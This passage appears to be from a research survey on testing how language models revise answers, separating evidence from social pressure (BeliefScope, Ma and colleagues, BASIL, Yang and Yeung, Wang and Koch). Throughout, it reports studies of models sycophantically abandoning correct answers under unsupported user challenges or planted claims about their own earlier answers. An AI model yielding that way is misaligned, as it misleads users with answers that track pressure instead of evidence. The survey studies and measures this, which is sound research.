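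### Scoring when several answers are defensible

Suppose a tester grades the lamp problem against the reference answer "burnt-out bulb". The tester would mark the answer "the lamp has come unplugged" wrong, although it explains the clues equally well. In formal tasks, a grading program can avoid this error by accepting any hypothesis from which the observations follow. INABHYD's weak accuracy metric does this, but it also accepts an answer that merely repeats the observations, so it needs a second measure such as simplicity.

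The ranking of models on explanations in ordinary language can depend on how the explanations are scored. *Wiring the 'Why'* found that DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations were the most similar to the reference answers on a set of stories with surprising outcomes. But in direct comparisons with explanations written by people, GPT-5.4 won 84.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 won 54.5%. A good explanation may differ from the reference answer.

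Using a language model as the judge solves part of the problem, because it can recognise the same explanation in different words. In the hacking cases, for example, it has to treat Sednit and APT28 as names for the same group. But the judge in *AbductionBench* still compares each answer with a single reference and scores it 1 or 0. An answer that names a closely related cause gets 0, as does one that hedges between two causes, even if the evidence so far can't distinguish them. The score therefore wouldn't reflect a model's improvement from a wild guess to a nearly correct answer. The researchers checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand and revised its prompts, but they did not systematically measure its accuracy.

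Tests of revision are better when they score how a model revises its explanation as well as its final answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) does this for medical cases on a scale from 1 to 5. A model gets 1 if it ignores important new evidence or revises in the wrong direction, 2 if it identifies the evidence as relevant but revises far too much or too little, and 3 if it revises in the right direction but doesn't properly weigh the evidence against how plausible each diagnosis was before. The model doesn't have to state any probabilities. The rubric draws on the script concordance test, a medical exam in which students judge how a new finding affects a diagnosis.

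Graders still have to agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. A tester can make this easier by including clues like the working kettle, which rules out the breaker for anyone who accepts how the kitchen is wired.

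## Telling evidence from social pressure

Suppose a model correctly says that a museum opened in 1891, then changes its answer to 1894 when the user replies "I don't think that's right". The change may be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users more than the evidence warrants. But if the user works at the museum, the reply is testimony from somebody likely to know, and a careful person might have reconsidered too. A tester who sees only the changed answer can't tell these cases apart.

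Varying only the pressure doesn't show whether a model can tell evidence from pressure. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) challenged models with philosophical arguments, such as the argument that nobody has a lasting self and so earlier commitments don't bind. According to a judge model, the tested models yielded at least partly on 23% to 87% of the 90 items. The benchmark has no condition in which new evidence makes revision the right response, so a model that ignored every argument would have got the best score.

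### Four versions of one case

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies evidence and pressure separately around a fixed statement. In one scenario, the statement is that a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics, and the symptoms fit either a viral or a bacterial infection. The evidence is a new laboratory culture that grows a harmful bacterium, and the pressure is a message from the clinic's director, who wants a prescription before the holiday closure.

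Each of these has a control, a message of the same kind that should carry no weight. In place of the culture result, the file mentions a provisional decision to prescribe that awaits an administrative signature. In place of the demand, the director asks to hear the final decision. Crossing the two factors gives four conditions. Suppose a model gives these probabilities, in percent, that the patient should receive antibiotics:

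| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 40 | 55 |
| New evidence | 65 | 75 |

The evidence effect E is the average change from adding the evidence, once without pressure and once with it. The pressure effect P is calculated the same way:

E = ½ × [(65 − 40) + (75 − 55)] = 22.5 points

P = ½ × [(55 − 40) + (75 − 65)] = 12.5 points

The two effects add up to 35 points, the whole change from 40 to 75. A tester who had only the 40 and the 75 couldn't tell how much of the change came from the culture and how much from the director. In half of the scenarios, the evidence and the pressure both count against the statement. Guo and Cui reverse the sign of the effects in those scenarios, so a positive effect always means movement towards the conclusion that the added message favours.

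Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If pressure raised the probability from 40 to 50 percent without the evidence but lowered it from 65 to 55 percent with the evidence, P would be zero. A companion measure therefore averages the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, and would be 10 points here.

The controls contain weak evidence. A provisional decision to prescribe suggests that some clinician favoured antibiotics, and a clinic director may have medical reasons for wanting them. If a model sensibly gives these hints a little weight, E will be too small, and P will include some reasonable response to testimony.

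The four conditions also can't show whether pressure changed the model's judgment or only its reply. Guo and Cui simulated both kinds of responder with the same total pressure effect. They could tell the two kinds apart only with a separate measurement of the judgment before the reply, which they don't have for real models.

### How the results depend on the setting

The main experiment used 36 scenarios from 12 fields, with three runs per condition. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answered without reasoning first. Each answer was a probability, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support), or a recommendation on a five-step scale. For choices and recommendations, an effect is the share of comparisons in which the answer moved towards the favoured conclusion, minus the share in which it moved away.

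| Model and format | Evidence effect | Pressure effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, probability | +5.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Qwen, choice | +0.35 | +0.12 |
| Qwen, recommendation | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Llama, probability | +0.6 points | −8.6 points |
| Llama, choice | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Llama, recommendation | +0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen's choices responded more to evidence than to pressure, but its recommendations responded more to pressure. Llama's probabilities moved away from what the stakeholder wanted and, on average, hardly responded to evidence. Nearly all of the 9.2-point difference between Llama's evidence effect (E) and pressure effect (P) comes from this movement against the pressure, so the difference is not a sign that Llama relies on evidence.

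Other details of the experimental setup also changed the results. When the control message told the reviewers to follow the case record, pressure seemed to move Qwen's choices away from the requested conclusion (−0.13), whereas with the neutral control it moved them towards that conclusion (+0.08). In the run that compared these controls, E minus P for Qwen's recommendations was +0.30 with the neutral control, but in the main experiment it was −0.22 with the same control and scenarios. The sampling settings, which Guo and Cui had made the same for both models in the main experiment, probably explain this difference.

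When the evidence counted against a proposal, both models on average recommended the proposal *more* strongly. Instead of rating the statement, they may have been rating the strength of the evidence or endorsing the opposite course of action. In a smaller test on 12 scenarios, a prompt that explained what each answer meant changed one of Gemma3-12B's evidence effects from negative to clearly positive.

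Instructions to resist pressure lowered Gemma's P by 9.0 points but increased its total movement under pressure by 6.7 points, because some answers now moved against the request, which psychologists call reactance. A model that rejects a diagnosis because the director wants it is still letting the director influence its answer. Adding an instruction to update on real evidence worked better, raising Gemma's response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points, though the 95% interval runs from 10.8 to 43.9.

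These are small models, and Llama gave the same choice in all three runs in only 49% of the conditions, so we can infer little from the figures about how models in general weigh evidence against pressure. The design is still sound, and a tester could use it with any model.

*The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization* (Atri, ICLR 2026) uses a related protocol that combines a "pressure ladder" with an "evidence toggle". As the names suggest, the tester raises the pressure in steps and separately switches the model's access to evidence on or off. In the antibiotics case, the steps might be a neutral request, a stated preference and a demand, each with and without the culture result. Testing several levels of pressure could reveal a point at which a model gives in, which testing a single level can't.

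Atri proposes the protocol and reports a pilot to show that it is feasible, so the work isn't yet evidence of how often models yield. The paper also proposes a checklist for research on logical reasoning, which adds measures of consistency, sensitivity to evidence, citation integrity and calibration to the usual scores.

### Abandoned answers and corrected mistakes

Ma and colleagues measured how often four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave in to unsupported challenges and how often they updated rationally on evidence. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra. After a correct answer, the user named a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model received support for the right one, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. The table gives average rates in percent.

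| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating: reference note | Rational updating: user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

All four models corrected themselves less often when the same note was presented as the user's claim. If they were simply trying to please the user, we would expect the opposite. The lower rate is defensible when the note states a fact the model can't check, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger. It is harder to defend in algebra, where the note is a worked solution that the model can check. Gemma's correction rate in algebra fell from 75.9% to 51.9%.

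Yielding rates are measured on questions the model first answered correctly, and updating rates on questions it first got wrong. A model probably knows less about the questions it gets wrong, so its answers to them should be easier to change. Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate of 70.5% and updating rate of 60.7% therefore don't show that pressure affects it more than evidence does. To compare their effects, a tester would have to send both kinds of message about the same questions, as Guo and Cui do.

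### What happens when developers train against yielding

Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of responses, rewarding them for keeping correct answers under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at correcting its mistakes in at least one of the two note conditions. Some of these losses were tiny, but others outweighed the benefit. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate fell by 33 points and its updating rate by 54. In Qwen3-8B, which yielded least to begin with, the training increased yielding on all four datasets.

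The two goals often conflict, but training for both together improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations. On obscure facts, for example, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 47 points less often and corrected itself 14 points more often.

To explain this, the researchers looked for the parts of each network that produce yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. They estimated how much each neuron and attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) shifted the model between the right and wrong answers after a follow-up message. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding were also among the 50 that most influenced updating, depending on the model. Pressure and evidence also shifted the networks' activations in similar directions, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

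Part of this similarity could come from how the shifts were measured. Both are measured from a conversation with no follow-up message, so both include the effect of receiving any second message, whatever it says. A neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again", would have been a better baseline. Removing the part that the two directions had in common helped only modestly. Afterward, 10 of 36 ways of adjusting the activations improved updating without increasing yielding, compared with 5 before.

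### Sycophancy as too much weight on the user

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests why the two behaviours are linked. Models constantly revise their answers based on the prompt, which is usually useful. On this view, a sycophantic answer comes from the same process when it gives too much weight to what the user says. The more familiar explanation is that training on human approval has taught models to please.

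The paper tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on questions they had answered correctly. The experimenters added a claim that a particular wrong option was right and varied the source of the claim. Models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than the user. They also adopted a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

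In another experiment, the model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers about equally in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models calculate in each conversation how to win approval. It doesn't rule out that training for approval taught them to give users' beliefs too much weight, because a trained habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

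Two stronger models show the same trade-off as the small ones. In a mixture of cases where adopting the user's position would help and cases where it would hurt, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a source described as trustworthy took the same position, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A test of sycophancy alone would strongly favour Opus and miss how rarely it followed that source. Prompts that warned models about deferring to the user also made them less responsive to other sources.

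The paper also has evidence of shared machinery that is stronger than the overlap in neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then yielded to users less often, while their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. They also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, even though the researchers hadn't used such corrections to choose the weights.

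The overlap is only partial. When the researchers chose weights using examples of reliable sources and no user opinions, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy reproduced 70–85% of the original set. Perhaps some of the sycophancy weights outside the overlap respond specifically to users. If so, a developer could suppress sycophancy without losing all of the useful updating.

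### When disagreement is evidence

A person's disagreement is arguably a new fact, and often an informative one, but the tests so far count certain messages as pressure on the grounds that they contain no new facts. Suppose users write "I don't think that's right" after 60% of a model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. The message is then twice as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes's rule, a model with a credence of 0.90 in its answer should lower it to about 0.82. It should still give the same answer, but with slightly less confidence. If the same user repeats the complaint, the model learns almost nothing more.

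Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, work out when disagreement should change the answer itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model has a credence p in A, and an independent source that is right with probability r says B. Then

odds of A after the testimony = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r]

These odds fall below 1, making B the better answer, only if r is greater than p. If a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, a model with a credence of 0.80 in A should lower it to 0.57 but keep its answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model should lower its credence to 0.31 and switch to B. A source that is right half the time should have no effect when there are only two possible answers, but it would deserve some weight if there were ten, because it would then be far better than chance.

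Under this rule, if Opus 5 was 95% sure of an answer, it was right to keep it when a source with 90% accuracy disagreed. Its reluctance to switch was a fault only when the source was more reliable than the model had reason to think it was itself. We can't tell how often that happened from the rate at which it adopted the source's answers.

Because another person's opinion may be evidence, *BASIL*, by Atwell and colleagues, compares the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's. A model estimates the probability of an outcome three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion that the outcome will occur, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. *BASIL* counts only the difference between the last two estimates as an effect of the user. For GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added only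 0.08. For Llama 3.2 1B, the third party's opinion had no clear effect, but attributing it to the user added 1.16.

The comparison assumes that the user's opinion deserves no more weight than a stranger's. That seems reasonable in these experiments, where models had to predict how conversations would end or judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, and had no reason to trust the user. The assumption wouldn't hold if the user were a doctor discussing their own patient.

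*BASIL* also has a Bayesian test. As in the late-parcel example, it compares the model's answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods, and counts the difference as error. Suppose the implied posterior is 0.70. If a model answers 0.55 on its own and 0.68 after hearing the user's opinion, its error shrinks, even though the opinion caused the change rather than the evidence. Atwell and colleagues found many such cases among models that had updated too little, and they don't count them as better reasoning.

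Sycophancy increased the error in models that had updated too much. This largely follows from the definitions, since an opinion that pushes an answer higher must make it worse if it is already too high. The test also conflicts with the idea behind *BASIL* that a rational agent treats an opinion as evidence. The implied posterior leaves the opinion out, so a model that weighted the opinion correctly would still appear to make an error.

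Yang and Yeung used their rule to test whether training can teach a model to tell reliable testimony from unreliable. They first used a conventional method that rewards Qwen2.5-7B both for resisting bare assertions and for accepting testimony. As they increased the weight on accepting testimony, the model went from following 0% of reliable sources to following 97%, but it also went from rejecting 85% of sources no better than a coin flip to rejecting none. The rewards didn't depend on whether the source was reliable, so the model learned only how much to defer.

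They then trained it on cases where each source stated its reliability and the right response depended on whether r was greater than p. Training raised its accuracy from 64% to 84%, and the model needed a more reliable source to change its answer when that answer was stronger. This suggests that the conflict Ma and colleagues found comes at least partly from what the training examples reward, and shared neurons evidently don't prevent a small model from learning the distinction.

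The new skill carried over from decimals to percentages, but not to phrases such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". The model also relied on a source's own claim about its reliability, even when a separate audit contradicted it. A user who falsely claims to be right 95% of the time would therefore probably persuade the model.

### Defending confident answers

The rule implies that a model should be harder to sway when it is more confident, and a tester can check this without knowing how reliable the user is. Pal and colleagues did so in the experiment mentioned earlier, where the sign of Llama's score depended on how they measured confidence. They challenged seven models' answers to questions about code, obscure facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. A positive score means a model kept its more confident answers more often, and the maximum is 1. *Do Large Language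 Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a 2025 conference paper on the same question, explains why such a measure is useful. The right amount of deference may depend on the task and the user, but whatever the amount, a model shouldn't give up its confident answers more readily than its doubtful ones.

When confidence was read from token probabilities, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88 across the four subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, and Pro scored −0.17 on the science questions. The three open models ranged from 0.04 to 0.76. A model's score in one subject was a poor predictor of its score in another.

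The score measures only whether the rate at which a model keeps its answers rises with confidence, not how much it rises. A model that kept 5% of its least confident answers and 8% of its most confident ones, with a steady rise in between, would score 1 despite giving up nearly all its answers. The score is therefore best read alongside the yielding rate. All seven models kept their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, though the size of the difference varied widely.

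Telling a model to stick to beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the others helped modestly, raising Llama's average from 0.59 to 0.75 when the experimenters estimated confidence from repeated answers. Asking models to state their confidence also helped most of them.

### Moral dilemmas

When a question has no answer key, a tester can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied 78 such questions, including whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Eight models rated their position on a seven-point scale between two options. They then varied who held a view, how many others shared it, or how far it was from the model's own, and measured how the model's probabilities for the seven points shifted.

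The clearest test kept the planted view the same and changed only its supposed source. GPT-4o came to prefer that view over its own 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% of the time when it was presented as the user's, and 17% of the time when it was presented as another AI's. Most of the effect came from the word "your" in "your previous answer". The five newer or more resistant models came to prefer the planted view only 12% to 42% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

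We can see a problem here without knowing the right answer, because the arguments for the view were the same each time. Still, a model that believed it had already thought the dilemma through might reasonably give its earlier conclusion some weight. Its mistake would then be partly that it believed a false statement about its own past, which a model usually can't check.

In another experiment, three other copies of the model being tested argued for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 steadily lost confidence as more copies disagreed with them. The other five models resisted when two copies disagreed and one agreed, and some yielded only when all three disagreed. Wang and Koch interpret this resistance as greater independence. But the copies also gave arguments, so some of the changes may have been a response to those arguments. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes,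 so agreement among three of them should count for less than agreement among three independent people.

Models also moved more readily towards views close to their own, typically closing 30–50% of the gap, compared with 7–24% for distant views. This could be a bias, since distance alone doesn't make a view wrong. It could also be sensible, because a model that leans strongly one way presumably gives the opposing reasons little weight, and a single argument for a distant view would have to outweigh all the reasons against it.

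The pattern did not hold for factual questions. In three of the four models tested on these, distance had no significant effect, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the false answers at all. Wang and Koch suggest that models treat moral and factual disagreement differently. With only 17 factual questions, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.
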